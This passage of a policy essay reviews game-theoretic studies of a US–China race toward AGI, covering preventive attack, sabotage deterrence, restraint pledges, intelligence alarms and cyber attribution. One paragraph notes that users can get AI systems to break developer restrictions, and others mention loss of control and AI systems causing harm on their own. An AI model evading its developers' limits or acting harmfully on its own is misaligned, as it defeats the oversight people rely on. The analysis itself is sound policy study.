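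Mueller also advises the leading country not to exaggerate what AGI will do for its armed forces. He admits that the US government has little control over such claims, because companies seeking investment have good reason to exaggerate.

### Riding out an attack

Nuclear planners say a force with a secure second strike can "ride out" an attack. In their AGI Rideout strategy, Frelinger and Mueller look to the Cold War for similar stability. They want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and to develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons, which may change quickly. The strategy is meant first to avoid disaster however the race to AGI unfolds, and also to leave future leaders as many choices as possible. It is not meant to win the race or slow it down.

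Countering the adversary's weapons matters most if the adversary pulls ahead. In the earlier model of a declining state, D attacked when its chance of winning a war was about to fall from 0.5 to 0.1. If preparation could keep that chance at 0.25, D could get up to 0.415 from peace, slightly more than the 0.40 it could expect from attacking, so it would wait. Defences can therefore remove the reason for attacking without cancelling the rival's whole advantage.

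AGI Rideout also does not rely on a rival's promises, though a country that has fallen far behind may be unable to build the countermeasures. Its benefits go mainly to the country that adopts it. If the United States became very hard to hurt, it would have less reason to strike first, but China would be no safer from American power unless China made similar preparations.

Mazarr proposes a strategy called Resilient Equilibrium, which combines resilience with mutual promises. The United States and China would formally pledge not to attack each other's AI programmes. Each would also need good intelligence about the other's progress and enough investment in AI to avoid falling decisively behind. Mazarr puts the most emphasis on resilience, by which he means protecting society as well as data centres through much stronger cybersecurity, better disaster recovery and practice in running essential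 services when some systems have failed. He argues that MAIM gets the Cold War backwards by making the threat of a first strike a permanent policy.

His strategy depends on his forecast that superintelligence will arrive in many small steps, much sooner in some fields than in others, and that many of its discoveries will take years to test and manufacture. If he is right, no country would suddenly become able to dominate the rest. The greater dangers would be separate events, such as a terrorist using AI to design a pathogen or an AI system causing harm on its own, and bombing a rival's data centres would not protect against most of them.

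Mazarr finds some support for this in how the two governments behave. American officials assume they are ahead and can stay ahead. Most reports suggest Chinese experts see a long contest in which using AI widely matters as much as having the best model.

If the forecast is right, no state will become dominant, so Mazarr's pledges will never have to restrain one. He concedes that everything could change if there were a single great threshold on the way to superintelligence. He hopes resilience would absorb the shock, but the pledges would then be of little use.

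Parts of the strategy also work against each other. Mazarr wants the United States to hide and disperse its AI facilities while learning as much as possible about China's. If China hid and dispersed its facilities too, the United States would learn less about them. And two countries that are each determined not to fall behind may end up racing each other.

Politicians would probably accept resilience more readily than restraint, because a government could adopt it without conceding anything to a rival. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) presents resilience and risk management as core elements of a competitive national strategy.

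### When restraint is an equilibrium

Whether two rivals can both hold back depends on what each would gain by cheating. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models this as a simple game. Two identical countries each make a single, simultaneous choice to develop AGI at a normal pace or to accelerate by neglecting safety. The country that gets there first receives *A*, and the other receives *B*. If either country accelerates, both lose *c*, the expected harm from accidents, misuse or war.

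Two countries that choose the same pace have an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to *x*. Accelerating against a rival that holds back therefore raises a country's chance of winning from 0.5 to 1 − *x*. Mutual restraint is an equilibrium, meaning that neither country gains by changing its choice alone, if this extra chance is worth less than the harm:

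(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) < *c*

Suppose that coming first is worth 100, coming second is worth 20, and *x* is 0.25. The left side is then 20. The table shows what a country can expect for two levels of harm. These numbers are only illustrative.

| | Harm of 10 | Harm of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 60 | 60 |
| It accelerates alone | 70 | 50 |
| It holds back alone | 30 | 10 |
| Both accelerate | 50 | 30 |

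When the harm is 10, a country does better by accelerating, whether or not its rival does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both countries end up with 50 although they would have had 60 if both had held back. When the harm is 30, mutual restraint is an equilibrium, but so is mutual acceleration, because a country that holds back alone still suffers the harm its rival causes and is likely to come second.

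With the larger harm, then, a country should hold back only if it thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to do the same. If the harm were 200, a chance above one in ten would be enough. A large shared danger can therefore make up for a lack of trust, provided both governments believe the danger is real. Abraham and colleagues conclude that the United States and China would need a common view of the risks and a way to check each other's conduct.

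They also study a longer game, in which AGI may or may not arrive in each round and both countries profit from ordinary AI progress in the meantime. Each can threaten to accelerate permanently as soon as the other does. If AGI is probably many rounds away, this threat can sustain restraint as long as the countries earn more per round when both hold back than when both accelerate. But the threat weakens as AGI approaches, because less time remains to punish cheating. If AGI is certain to arrive in the next round, the condition for restraint is the same as in the one-round game. An agreement that has worked for years could therefore break down when AGI is near and restraint matters most.

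In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) reaches a more pessimistic result. He also begins with a one-round prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. Cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but in equilibrium both adopt a policy of sabotage. He then adds "wonder weapons", repeated play and the possibility of preemptive strikes, and each makes the rivalry worse. He finds conditions that could support cooperation only when he includes risks that accumulate and threaten both countries, such as misuse or loss of control.

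Repeated play can support restraint in one study but intensifies competition in the other, so the result depends heavily on how the modeller sets up the game. In both, shared danger is the main reason to cooperate. Neither study can establish how large that danger is, and a government confident that its own scientists can control AGI will see little reason to hold back. Abraham and colleagues' model also leaves out preventive attack, since each country can only choose how fast to go.

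### Promises by a dominant state

The main objection to restraint is again the commitment problem. A state would be least bound by its promises once it had a decisive strategic advantage, and a rival that foresaw this would have little reason to trust its promises now.

*Demonstrating Restraint*, by Liam Patell and Oliver Guest, addresses the objection. It examines how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use such an advantage to threaten their survival, which Patell and Guest call "trampling". They argue that this is also difficult because intentions change. A new president may want different things, and so may the current one once domination becomes possible.

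In one game-theoretic model, the United States is either restrained or aggressive, and its rival can't tell which. The rival first decides whether to start a preventive war, in which each side would lose *L*. If it waits, the United States acquires a decisive advantage. An aggressive United States would gain *G* by using that advantage against its rival, while a restrained one would gain nothing.

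The United States cannot prove its good intentions by spending a large sum at once, because an aggressive government would be willing to spend even more than a restrained one. If the spending would prevent the war, a restrained government would pay up to *L*, while an aggressive one would pay up to *L* + *G* because it would also get the chance to trample its rival later. A penalty that the United States incurs only if it breaks its promise is more useful, but it has to be at least as large as *G*, which could be enormous. Patell and Guest doubt that damage to America's reputation would be enough. Voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the country gained from it, and foreign governments might no longer be able to punish the United States.

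One proposal is therefore to look for penalties that even a dominant state would find hard to escape. For example, the United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. If it attacked a rival, the host could seize or destroy the chips. To prevent this, the United States would have to strike the host and the rival at the same time, which is harder than striking the rival alone. But nobody knows how many chips would be enough to deter an attack, since a loss that looks huge today might be trivial to a country that AI had made far richer.

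Another possibility is a device that would automatically cut the power to important military data centres if it detected an American first strike. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran was similar in that a complaint of serious violations would restore UN sanctions unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. A false alarm from the device could be disastrous, however, and the United States might build new data centres without one.

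Patell and Guest also consider "active shields", weapons that can fire only after an enemy attacks. They would have to make up a large part of the American arsenal, and rivals would have to be able to verify how they worked. Both sides would have reason to fool the sensors, the owner to unlock the weapons for a first strike and the enemy to keep them locked during its own attack. A missile that disabled itself on entering a rival's airspace would be simpler, because it would only need to detect its own location.

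Developers could instead build the restriction into the AI itself by training it to refuse any request that would help trample another country. But users can already get AI systems to do things their developers have forbidden. A rival would also have to make sure that the United States had no secret system without the restriction. Even an AI that refused to design weapons might make scientific discoveries that people could turn into weapons.

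Patell and Guest think the United States is very unlikely to accept such limits on its sovereignty today, but they suggest steps it could take much sooner. Developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how their models should behave. The president could appoint officials with a record of restraint, and Congress could tighten its control over covert action and secret weapons programmes. Congress could also demand a say before any first strike, but it would have to draft the law carefully. A 2014 bill defined significant armed conflict as combat that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, but an attack by AI-controlled weapons might involve no troops and be over in hours. Such reforms could backfire if rivals took them as a sign that the United States expected to have new weapons soon.

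Patell and Guest are more hopeful about rivals that doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States is about to get one, or that it would use one to dominate others. In the earlier model, with total domination as the feared outcome, D attacks if it thinks the chance of being dominated is above about 44 per cent. If D were certain that the United States would gain the advantage, it would have to be persuaded that the chance of abuse was lower than that. If D thought the advantage only 60 per cent likely, it would wait even if it put the chance of abuse, if the United States gained it, as high as 74 per cent.

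Modest reassurance could prevent a war, but only if the rival is close to the point of attacking. A law passed by Congress will not change the mind of a government that already expects to be crushed. Time may also help, because a rival that expects to catch up eventually has to trust American promises only until then.

Some Americans may see all this as an undue concession to adversaries. Patell and Guest answer that the United States would be acting in its own interest, since even a war it won would probably be extremely damaging. They note that at some points in the Cold War the country designed its nuclear forces to keep the balance stable, even though other designs would have been better for winning a war.

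### A cartel for military AI

Vaynman and Volpe, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, favour making AI's military uses visible over restricting AI itself. They expect AI to make weapons harder to recognise. For example, a navy could fit missile launchers to a crewless cargo ship that looks like any other from outside. Its rivals might then suspect every cargo ship.

But they argue that political choices can also make weapons easier to recognise. In the early 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union deployed space rockets and long-range nuclear missiles in much the same way. By the 1970s both countries had moved their missiles to remote underground silos to protect them, while their space programmes kept large liquid-fuelled rockets above ground. This made the two kinds of rocket easy to tell apart, though neither country did it for arms control.

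Vaynman and Volpe want the leading states and AI companies to create a similar difference on purpose. Members of their "AI cartel" would put digital watermarks in military AI systems, run them on special chips or isolated networks, and design them so that auditors could follow their reasoning. The cartel would share advanced military AI only with countries that accepted its rules. Vaynman and Volpe model it on the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate nuclear exports and kept sensitive technology from India until 2008.

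They expect companies to join for commercial reasons, because governments are major customers and exclusion can be expensive. The American chemical industry supported the Chemical Weapons Convention partly because staying outside it could have cost companies $600 million a year.

A watermark would identify a marked system as military, but a government that wanted to hide a weapon would leave the mark out. Inspectors would have to look inside civilian systems to catch it, and Vaynman and Volpe themselves think states will refuse such access. The cartel would therefore be better at preventing needless suspicion between states that follow the rules than at catching one that cheats.

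Vaynman and Volpe say the cartel would work only if no state could gain a massive advantage by reaching AGI first, hiding military AI brought little lasting benefit, and the rules did not expose valuable company secrets. They expect the first condition to hold because they think the leading powers will reach each stage of AI at nearly the same time. A government that feared a sudden and decisive American lead would disagree and would have no reason to rely on the cartel. States would find the rules easiest to accept while they were still roughly level, but Vaynman and Volpe think time is probably running out, because military and civilian AI become harder to separate as both spread.

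## Can states recognise a decisive AI lead in advance?

A government that means to stop a rival's AI project, by threatening sabotage or attacking, has to choose when to act. If it acts years too early, it risks a war over research that might have come to nothing, but if it waits too long, the rival may already be too strong to stop. Governments that feared a rival's nuclear programme had physical milestones to go by. Israel bombed Osirak before the reactor started up, and international inspectors count highly enriched uranium containing about 25 kilograms of uranium-235 as enough for one bomb. Mazarr sees no obvious threshold of this kind for AI. He also finds it hard to imagine that intelligence about a rival's progress would be reliable enough to justify starting a war.

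### Power spread across an economy

A decisive lead in AI is hard to recognise partly because a lead can mean many things. An article by Colin Kahl and Jim Mitre, cited in the collection edited by Kreps and colleagues, counts five separate AI races between the United States and China. Mueller lists four advantages that enthusiasts expect AGI to give a state: military and cyber power that nobody can resist, defences that would stop even a large nuclear attack, explosive economic growth, and tools for manipulating an adversary's politics. A rival would have to look for each of these in a different place, and a country could be far ahead in one and behind in another.

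A better AI model also gives an army no advantage unless the army uses it. Many of the senior national security leaders interviewed for *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, considered adoption the decisive factor. Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, compared armed forces that cannot absorb AI to a man at a feast with his jaw wired shut. Pruet and colleagues suggest that AI users may be repeating the experience of early factory owners, who used electricity only to replace a central source of mechanical power. Mueller assumes that major economies and armed forces will need more than a few years to adopt AGI widely after it arrives.

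Slow adoption gives a rival time to catch up, but it also separates the technical breakthrough from its military effects. Pruet and colleagues imagine that AI makes research on undersea sensing ten times faster by 2030, so that by 2040 the field has advanced as far as planners had expected by 2130. To see the danger to its submarines, a rival would have to follow sonar research and naval purchasing, because it could not tell from watching data centres when the danger became serious.

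Factories still have to build undersea sensors, and navies have to install them and train people to use them. This takes years, and some of it is visible. A cyberweapon requires almost none of this work, so a rival would probably get the least warning of weapons that are mostly software.

### What a rival can see

In the late 1950s many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was well ahead in long-range missiles, but by 1961 satellite photographs had shown that it was not. Parts of the AI industry are also easy to see from outside. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Brundage considers computing hardware the most promising thing to watch. American companies such as Nvidia, working with TSMC in Taiwan, Samsung in South Korea and ASML in the Netherlands, produce most of the world's advanced AI chips. Large data centres need land and huge amounts of electricity. Brundage thinks that countries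 can already make informed estimates of how much computing power others have.

It is harder to know what they do with it.

| What a rival can observe | What it can learn | What it still has to guess |
|---|---|---|
| Chip purchases | Roughly how much computing power a country has | Who is using it, since a company can rent chips abroad |
| Construction and power use | Where the largest projects are | Whether the chips are training a new model or serving customers |
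| Hiring and publications | Which problems a laboratory is working on | Which of them it has solved |
| Released models | The least that a laboratory can do | What its unreleased models can do |

Brundage doubts that signals visible from outside will be enough to tell whether a country is using its computing power for civilian or military purposes. These signals also reveal little about algorithms, which determine how much a developer gets out of each chip. Jason Ross Arnold, in his critique of MAIM for AI Frontiers, argues that rivals need to track new algorithms, new model designs and more efficient ways of learning from data as closely as they track hardware. His example is R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. DeepSeek built it with much less money and hardware than American companies needed for their leading models. Senior officials from both the Biden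 and Trump administrations said it had surprised them.

Suppose spies can estimate a laboratory's computing power to within 10 per cent, but know only that its secret methods are between one and three times as efficient as published ones. Their highest estimate of what the laboratory could achieve would then be almost four times their lowest. An exact count of its chips would only reduce this to three times.

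Outsiders also have trouble judging unreleased models. Brundage reports that outside testers now typically get between a few days and a few weeks with a new model before its release, whereas two years earlier companies sometimes held a finished model back for many months. Shorter delays make released models a better guide to hidden ones, but a company that feared sabotage could lengthen the delay again or keep its best model for its own research. This matters a great deal for MAIM because its supporters' proposed red line is a recursion, which would take place inside a laboratory. To learn how much of the laboratory's research AI was doing, outsiders would have to trust the laboratory's figures or steal them.

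Even the laboratory that built a model may not know exactly what it can do. Since late 2024, developers have built models that can use more computing power to reason before they answer. Pruet and colleagues point out that this makes a model's capabilities harder to establish, because the model may fail a task when it reasons briefly and succeed when it reasons for long enough. A dangerous ability could therefore appear without any new model, because the owner had decided to use more computing power on each answer.

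The experts also disagree widely about dates. Brundage predicts that by the end of 2027 computers will do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. Mueller does not expect AGI before the 2030s, and Kreps thinks full AGI is 15 to 30 years away. Part of the gap exists because they define AGI differently, but a government would have to settle on one definition before deciding what should trigger an attack. None of the people Pruet and colleagues interviewed felt confident predicting the future of AI and security. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, said that decision-makers hear both that AI will end the human race and that it cannot add four-digit numbers.

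Spies can fill some of these gaps. Delaney expects China to follow American AI closely and doubts that American laboratories will be secure enough to prevent it. Arnold thinks American spies have the harder job because leading Chinese companies have close ties to the state, which faces few legal limits when it hunts for foreign agents. But those companies increasingly publish their models. If Delaney and Arnold are right, China has more reason to fear being left behind but is also better informed, which should at least reduce the chance that it attacks by mistake.

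### False alarms and missed warnings

Arnold describes two errors a government could make. It might see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that China had begun a dash for superintelligence, when it was only preparing a nationwide cloud-computing service. Or it might miss a powerful new model design and do nothing until it was too late.

The value of an alarm depends on how often analysts raise false ones and on how likely the government thought the danger was beforehand. The table shows the chance that an alarm is correct, assuming that analysts raise one in 90 per cent of the cases in which a rival is close to a decisive lead. The numbers are only illustrative.

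| Chance of danger before the alarm | If analysts raise it in 10% of harmless cases | If analysts raise it in 1% of harmless cases |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 16% | 65% |
| 20% | 69% | 96% |

In the earlier model, a declining state that feared total domination attacked if it thought the chance of that outcome was above about 44 per cent. With the less reliable analysts, a government that initially put the chance at 2 per cent would therefore do nothing after an alarm, even if the danger was real. With the more reliable analysts, it would attack, and about one in three of those attacks would hit a harmless project. Better intelligence therefore prevents many mistaken attacks by governments already inclined to believe an alarm, but it can also make a hesitant government confident enough to attack.

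The hesitant government could instead wait for more evidence. A second alarm from an independent source would raise its estimate from 16 to 62 per cent. Arnold worries that AI might advance too quickly for a government to wait. A government that knew it might never get a second alarm would be tempted to act on the first.

A state that expects sabotage has reason to look less advanced than it is, and Arnold suggests that China might spread false information to do so. Spying on a rival's progress can raise tensions, because a spy who learns how far a project has got may also learn how to copy it.

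Hendrycks and Khoja give Arnold the same answer they give their other critics, that these dangers come from the race rather than from MAIM. They expect inspections to reduce the uncertainty eventually, and call recent work on inspection methods, including ways to verify chip locations, promising but early. Arnold had already objected that the plan relies partly on AI-assisted inspection tools, which might not exist until a rival had passed the critical point.

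MAIM's escalation ladder suits poor information, because a government that sees only a 16 per cent chance of danger can step up its spying instead of bombing. But threatening to sabotage projects that look too advanced also encourages their owners to hide them, so until inspections begin, MAIM may worsen the evidence it relies on.

### How likely is a preventive attack?

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, ask when the race for AGI would lead a government to attack. RAND later published a version of the paper as *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. They identify four variables:

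1. what kind of shift in power the government expects, including how large, fast and lasting it will be;
2. how well the various kinds of preventive attack would work;
3. what those attacks would cost;
4. how certain the government is that conflict will come anyway, either as a war or as intolerable demands from a stronger rival.

After applying these variables to three scenarios, they conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. This puts them near the sceptical end of the debate, while Hendrycks and Khoja are near the other end. They also find that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one.

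The second finding is a little surprising, because in the model of a declining state, a laggard facing collapse has a stronger motive to attack than a leader whose advantage would only fade. But the model assumes that both sides can foresee the change. In reality, a laggard has to infer its rival's progress from chip purchases and building sites, while a state that already has AGI knows what the technology can do and what a rival would need to build it. That state may also have better means of attack.

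Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2025) quotes the published version in his newsletter, *Import AI 430*. The paper says a preventive attack is most likely if leaders believe AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and think the first country to develop and adopt AGI will keep its advantage. If AI spreads slowly through economies and armed forces, a country that is behind may feel it still has time to catch up.

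In another passage that Clark quotes, Burdette and Demelash say leaders might gamble on war only if they believed that AGI would permanently change the balance of power, that this would leave them at the mercy of enemies bent on destroying them, that force could prevent it, and that an attack would not lead to a general war. If each belief had a 50% chance and was independent of the others, a government would hold all four about one time in sixteen. The true figure could be higher, because a leader who expects the worst of a rival is likely to expect the worst of its technology too. Still, the overall risk can be low even if no single belief is far-fetched.

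### Is ambiguity or speed the greater danger?

Kreps starts from the security dilemma, which she takes from the political scientist Robert Jervis. When one state cannot tell whether another's new weapons are meant for defence or attack, it assumes the worst and arms itself, which alarms the other. She blames this uncertainty for the crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba between 1945 and 1962. She expects full AGI to take decades, so she foresees a long period in which states know something important is coming but can't tell how close anyone is to it.

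She therefore thinks that a faster race could be safer, and that AGI itself might help. Governments could use it to predict how a rival would probably interpret a blockade, or what damage sanctions would do at home. If several governments used similar simulations, they might at least agree on the likely consequences of a move. This assumes that leaders would trust the forecasts, and that no government would tune its simulation to support what it already wanted to do.

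Her argument depends on openness as well as speed. She assumes that the main governments and companies can follow each other's progress through published test results, the scale of training and similar signs. She admits that this creates a prisoner's dilemma, because a country that reveals its progress while its rival hides its own may put itself at a disadvantage. She replies that states can open up step by step, and that even rivals want to avoid a catastrophic mistake.

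Brundage expects an intermediate degree of openness by default. He objects to the speed of the race, which tempts competitors to cut corners. Companies already release models with flaws they knew about or could easily have found. The policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, as he read them in 2025, each said the company might relax its safeguards if others did. He also points out that the superpowers set up a hotline only after the Cuban missile crisis had frightened them, and a fast race would leave governments less time to learn from such a crisis.

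On a rough calculation, a 20-year race with a 1 per cent risk each year of war by miscalculation carries a total risk of about 18 per cent. Finishing in three years at the same yearly risk would cut the total to 3 per cent, as Kreps hopes. But if the faster pace raised the yearly risk above about 6.5 per cent, the short race would be more dangerous. Kreps therefore has to show that leaders in a hurry would make only somewhat more mistakes a year, and Brundage that they would make many more.

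Brundage's argument is more convincing as long as laboratories and governments keep their most important work secret. In a fast and secret race the ambiguous period is shorter, but governments also have less time to check whether each alarm is real. Kreps's case would be much stronger if governments first agreed on what they would show each other. Brundage suggests starting with modest steps, such as visiting each other's research facilities and giving advance notice of major new models. Neither would require a government to reveal how its models work.

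### Why beliefs matter more than facts

Mueller argues that the pace of progress towards AGI matters less for deterrence than what decision-makers believe about it. The table of alarms shows that, with the less reliable analysts, two governments could receive the same report and reach opposite decisions because one's initial estimate was 2 per cent and the other's was 20.

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports something similar from a series of RAND exercises in which participants advised the US government on how to respond to the development of an AGI. Their advice depended on how much time they thought there was, which depended on how they defined AGI. Those who believed AGI would give a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. Officials would normally use those procedures to challenge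 a doubtful intelligence report, so the people most inclined to act on a warning might also be the least likely to have it checked.

Government advisers therefore face a difficult choice about what to tell leaders. One expert interviewed by Pruet and colleagues said that leaders have enough information about AI but lack a "visceral belief" in it, and the paper recommends that they get more direct experience of it. Yet if Burdette and Demelash are right, leaders who believed in a sudden and decisive AGI would be more likely to attack. Clark sees the same problem, though he notes that most people would find it crazy to keep policymakers uninformed. Silence would hardly work anyway, since AI companies constantly advertise their ambitions. But advisers can tell leaders how slowly armed forces absorb new technology as well as how fast AI is improving.

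### What American and Chinese leaders have said and done

American governments have treated AI as a contest since at least 2022. According to The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, stressed the importance of advanced computing in a speech that autumn. The Biden administration then spent two years restricting Chinese companies' access to advanced AI chips and the means of making them. In April 2025 the Trump administration banned exports of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. In July it published an AI plan titled *Winning the Race*.

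But Kreps notes that the same AI plan endorses open-weight models, which anyone can download. That endorsement and the later decision to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China suggest that the government wants to stay ahead in a long competition. They give little sign that it has identified a point at which it would attack.

The Chinese government has stated its aims in similar terms. Arnold writes that China's leading laboratories describe their goals as part of a national strategy to lead the world in AI by 2030, whereas the large American ones openly say they are trying to build AGI or superintelligence. In 2025 China also released a global action plan calling for international cooperation on developing and regulating AI. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American defence think tank, dismisses such proposals, arguing that China accepts the benefits of trade agreements while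 avoiding their obligations, and that regulations would mainly hold back the United States. This criticism of China's record may be fair, but it doesn't show whether Chinese leaders fear American AI enough to attack it.

States may not yet be able to recognise a decisive AI lead in advance. Delaney notes that influential people in China seem more sceptical than Americans that large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots, will lead to superintelligence. If the sceptics are wrong, China could fail to recognise a decisive American lead until very late, despite its good intelligence gathering. It would then be less likely to attack, but also less likely to make the threats that MAIM relies on.

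Mueller's suggestion that China might copy American advances and put them to use sooner supports the same conclusion. He adds that Chinese leaders may doubt whether Washington could control and use an AGI that belonged to a private company. Copying looks practical for now. Brundage cites a RAND study that found the leading AI companies were years away from reliably keeping out the most capable state hackers. He also mentions reports that a hacker broke into OpenAI in 2023 and that a Chinese national stole trade secrets from Google.

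A country that plans to copy the leader has good reason not to damage the leader's laboratories. But to copy the United States, China needs access to American research and enough chips to use it. If American companies became much harder to penetrate and export controls tightened again, Chinese leaders would lose much of their chance to catch up and would know less about how far behind they were.

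## Can the attacker be identified?

A country that fell far behind in AI might not dare to bomb the leader's data centres, but it could try to sabotage them in secret. It would be more tempted to do this if the leader was unlikely to identify it. Attribution matters a great deal for deterrence by punishment, because a state can only retaliate against an attacker it has identified. It matters very little for deterrence by denial, because a well-defended laboratory keeps out Chinese, Russian and criminal hackers without its owner needing to know who they are.

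### The condition for deterrence by punishment

The threat of punishment deters an attack if:

chance of identification and punishment × penalty > gain from attacking

If the attacker would gain 10 and the penalty is 30, the chance of punishment has to be above one third to deter the attack. Suppose the victim notices 80 per cent of attacks, identifies the attacker in 70 per cent of those cases and then retaliates in 60 per cent of them. The overall chance of punishment is 33.6 per cent, which is just enough. If the victim retaliated against only half of the attackers it identified, the chance would fall to 28 per cent and the attack would be worth making.

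The victim could also threaten a heavier penalty. If the attacker had only a 10 per cent chance of getting caught, a penalty above 100 would in theory be enough to deter it. But a heavier penalty does more harm if it falls on the wrong country, so a victim that is unsure who attacked is less likely to carry out the threat.

Wrongful punishment also weakens deterrence, because a state that may be punished even if it does nothing has less to lose by attacking. If the victim has a 20 per cent chance of punishing a state for an attack it didn't make, the chance of punishment after a real attack must be above 53 per cent to deter it.

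In the early 2000s, hackers broke into several American military networks and took helicopter specifications, flight-planning software and plans for a NASA Mars orbiter. Investigators traced the intrusions, later known as Titan Rain, to internet addresses in China, but the United States did not retaliate. Kellogg Insight's *How Governments Can Better Defend Themselves Against Cyberattacks* attributes this to uncertainty about who was responsible.

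The political scientist Joseph Nye argues in *Deterrence and Dissuasion in Cyberspace* (2017) that the attribution problem does little to weaken defence, taboos, or economic ties that would make an attack hurt the attacker too. He is most convincing about defence, because a taboo can hardly damage an attacker's reputation if nobody knows whom to blame. But the Stimson Center's *Beyond Denial* (2025) argues that strategies built mainly on defence and resilience are proving inadequate. It calls for legal proceedings, sanctions and other consequences for attackers, all of which would require attribution.

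### Several suspects

*Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) models a victim with several possible attackers. At most one of them gets an opportunity to attack, and that attacker decides whether to take it. The victim then sees some evidence, which may be misleading, and decides whether to retaliate and against whom. Suppose the victim always gains 0.25 from retaliating but also loses 1 if the target is innocent. It should then retaliate only when it is more than 75 per cent sure that the target is guilty.

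The victim may not notice an attack. While the Stuxnet worm was damaging Iran's centrifuges, the Iranians blamed faulty parts, incompetent engineers or saboteurs at home. The victim may also blame the wrong party. When hackers broke into American military networks in 1998, investigators at first suspected Iraq, and the United States sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi, where the attacks seemed to come from. The culprits were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel. Or the victim may report an attack that never happened. In 2018 the Democratic National Committee told the FBI about an apparent Russian attempt to hack its voter database, which turned out to be a test by hackers working for the party's Michigan branch.

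The model's main finding is that one state's aggression can lead others to attack more, because it draws suspicion away from them. If North Korea becomes more aggressive, it becomes the more likely culprit in any given attack, and Russia comes under less suspicion. Russia then has less to fear from retaliation, so it attacks more often too. An attacker can also shift suspicion by imitating another state. According to American officials, Russian military intelligence used North Korean internet addresses when it attacked the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics. In the model, the best state to imitate is one that is already aggressive and whose attacks are easy to detect and recognise.

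Concentrating on one or two rivals is therefore risky. If the United States threatened only China and Russia, other countries could attack more freely, and their attacks would make Chinese and Russian ones harder to identify.

### When better detection weakens deterrence

Reducing false alarms always strengthens deterrence in this model, because a victim that trusts its alarms is more willing to act on them. Detecting more attacks also strengthens deterrence if the victim can tell who carried out the newly detected ones, but can weaken it otherwise. Baliga and colleagues illustrate this with an invented example in which Iran faces possible attacks from Israel and Saudi Arabia, and retaliates only when more than 75 per cent sure of the culprit.

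At first Iran misses a third of Israeli attacks, and the rest look Israeli. A third of Saudi attacks go unnoticed, a third look Israeli and a third look Saudi. Iran then improves its detection and notices every Israeli attack, but the ones it used to miss now look Saudi.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Iran's confidence that an Israeli-looking attack is Israeli | 76% | 67% |
| Iran's confidence that a Saudi-looking attack is Saudi | 100% | 50% |
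| Iran's response | Retaliates after both | Never retaliates |
| Share of its opportunities that Israel uses | 80% | 100% |
| Share of its opportunities that Saudi Arabia uses | 50% | 100% |

Iran can no longer trust that a Saudi-looking attack is Saudi, so it stops retaliating after those attacks. Saudi Arabia then attacks whenever it can. Because some of its attacks look Israeli, Iran's confidence that an Israeli-looking attack is Israeli drops to about 62 per cent, and it stops retaliating after those as well. Israel now faces no retaliation either, so it attacks at every opportunity. This raises Iran's confidence, but only to 67 per cent.

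Better evidence can backfire even with a single suspect. Suppose that North Korea's gain from attacking is a third of the penalty, as in the first calculation, and that the United States will retaliate if it is at least 50 per cent sure that North Korea attacked. An attack sets off an alarm three times in four, but when nobody has attacked there is a false alarm one time in four. North Korea then attacks at a quarter of its opportunities.

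The United States then learns to recognise a piece of code that only North Korea uses, and finds it in a quarter of all attacks. An alarm without the code is now weaker evidence than before. If North Korea went on attacking at the same rate, such an alarm would have only a 40 per cent chance of being real, and the United States would ignore it. The United States would then punish only the quarter of attacks that contain the code, but it needs to punish a third to deter North Korea. North Korea therefore attacks more often, until alarms without the code are credible enough for the United States to act on them again. It ends up attacking at a third of its opportunities.

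Both results hold only if the attackers know roughly how good the victim's detection is. A government that improved its detection in complete secrecy could only gain. The model also assumes that the victim wants to punish a culprit it is sure about, and it ends once the victim has done so. A nuclear power caught attacking might hit back after being punished, so its victim may hesitate even with good evidence.

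Baliga and colleagues conclude that a government should commit in advance to retaliate more than it would otherwise want to. Their article *A Potent-but-Patient Approach to Cyber-Deterrence* (2019) recommends retaliating aggressively when the origin of an attack is clear and holding back when it isn't. In its hypothetical example, secret plans for a fighter jet are stolen and the evidence points to China, but others could easily have faked it. In *The Case for a Cyber Deterrence Plan that Works*, they discuss calls to hold governments responsible for any cyberattack launched from their territory, whoever carried it out. Such a strict policy suits nuclear deterrence, where there is almost no chance of retaliating against the wrong country. That chance is considerable after a cyberattack, and Baliga and colleagues warn that a mistake could escalate into a catastrophic conflict.

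### Large attacks and small ones

The political scientist Jon Lindsay, in *Tipping the Scales* (2015), is more optimistic about attributing the attacks that matter most. He argues that attribution depends partly on the resources the victim is willing to commit. A government may ignore a minor theft, but after a major attack it will have its intelligence agencies investigate and accept the consequences of retaliating. A large operation against a well-protected target is also harder for the attacker, who needs longer to prepare and has to keep up the deception throughout. Lindsay uses this to explain why anonymous attacks are common against low-value targets and rare against high-value ones.

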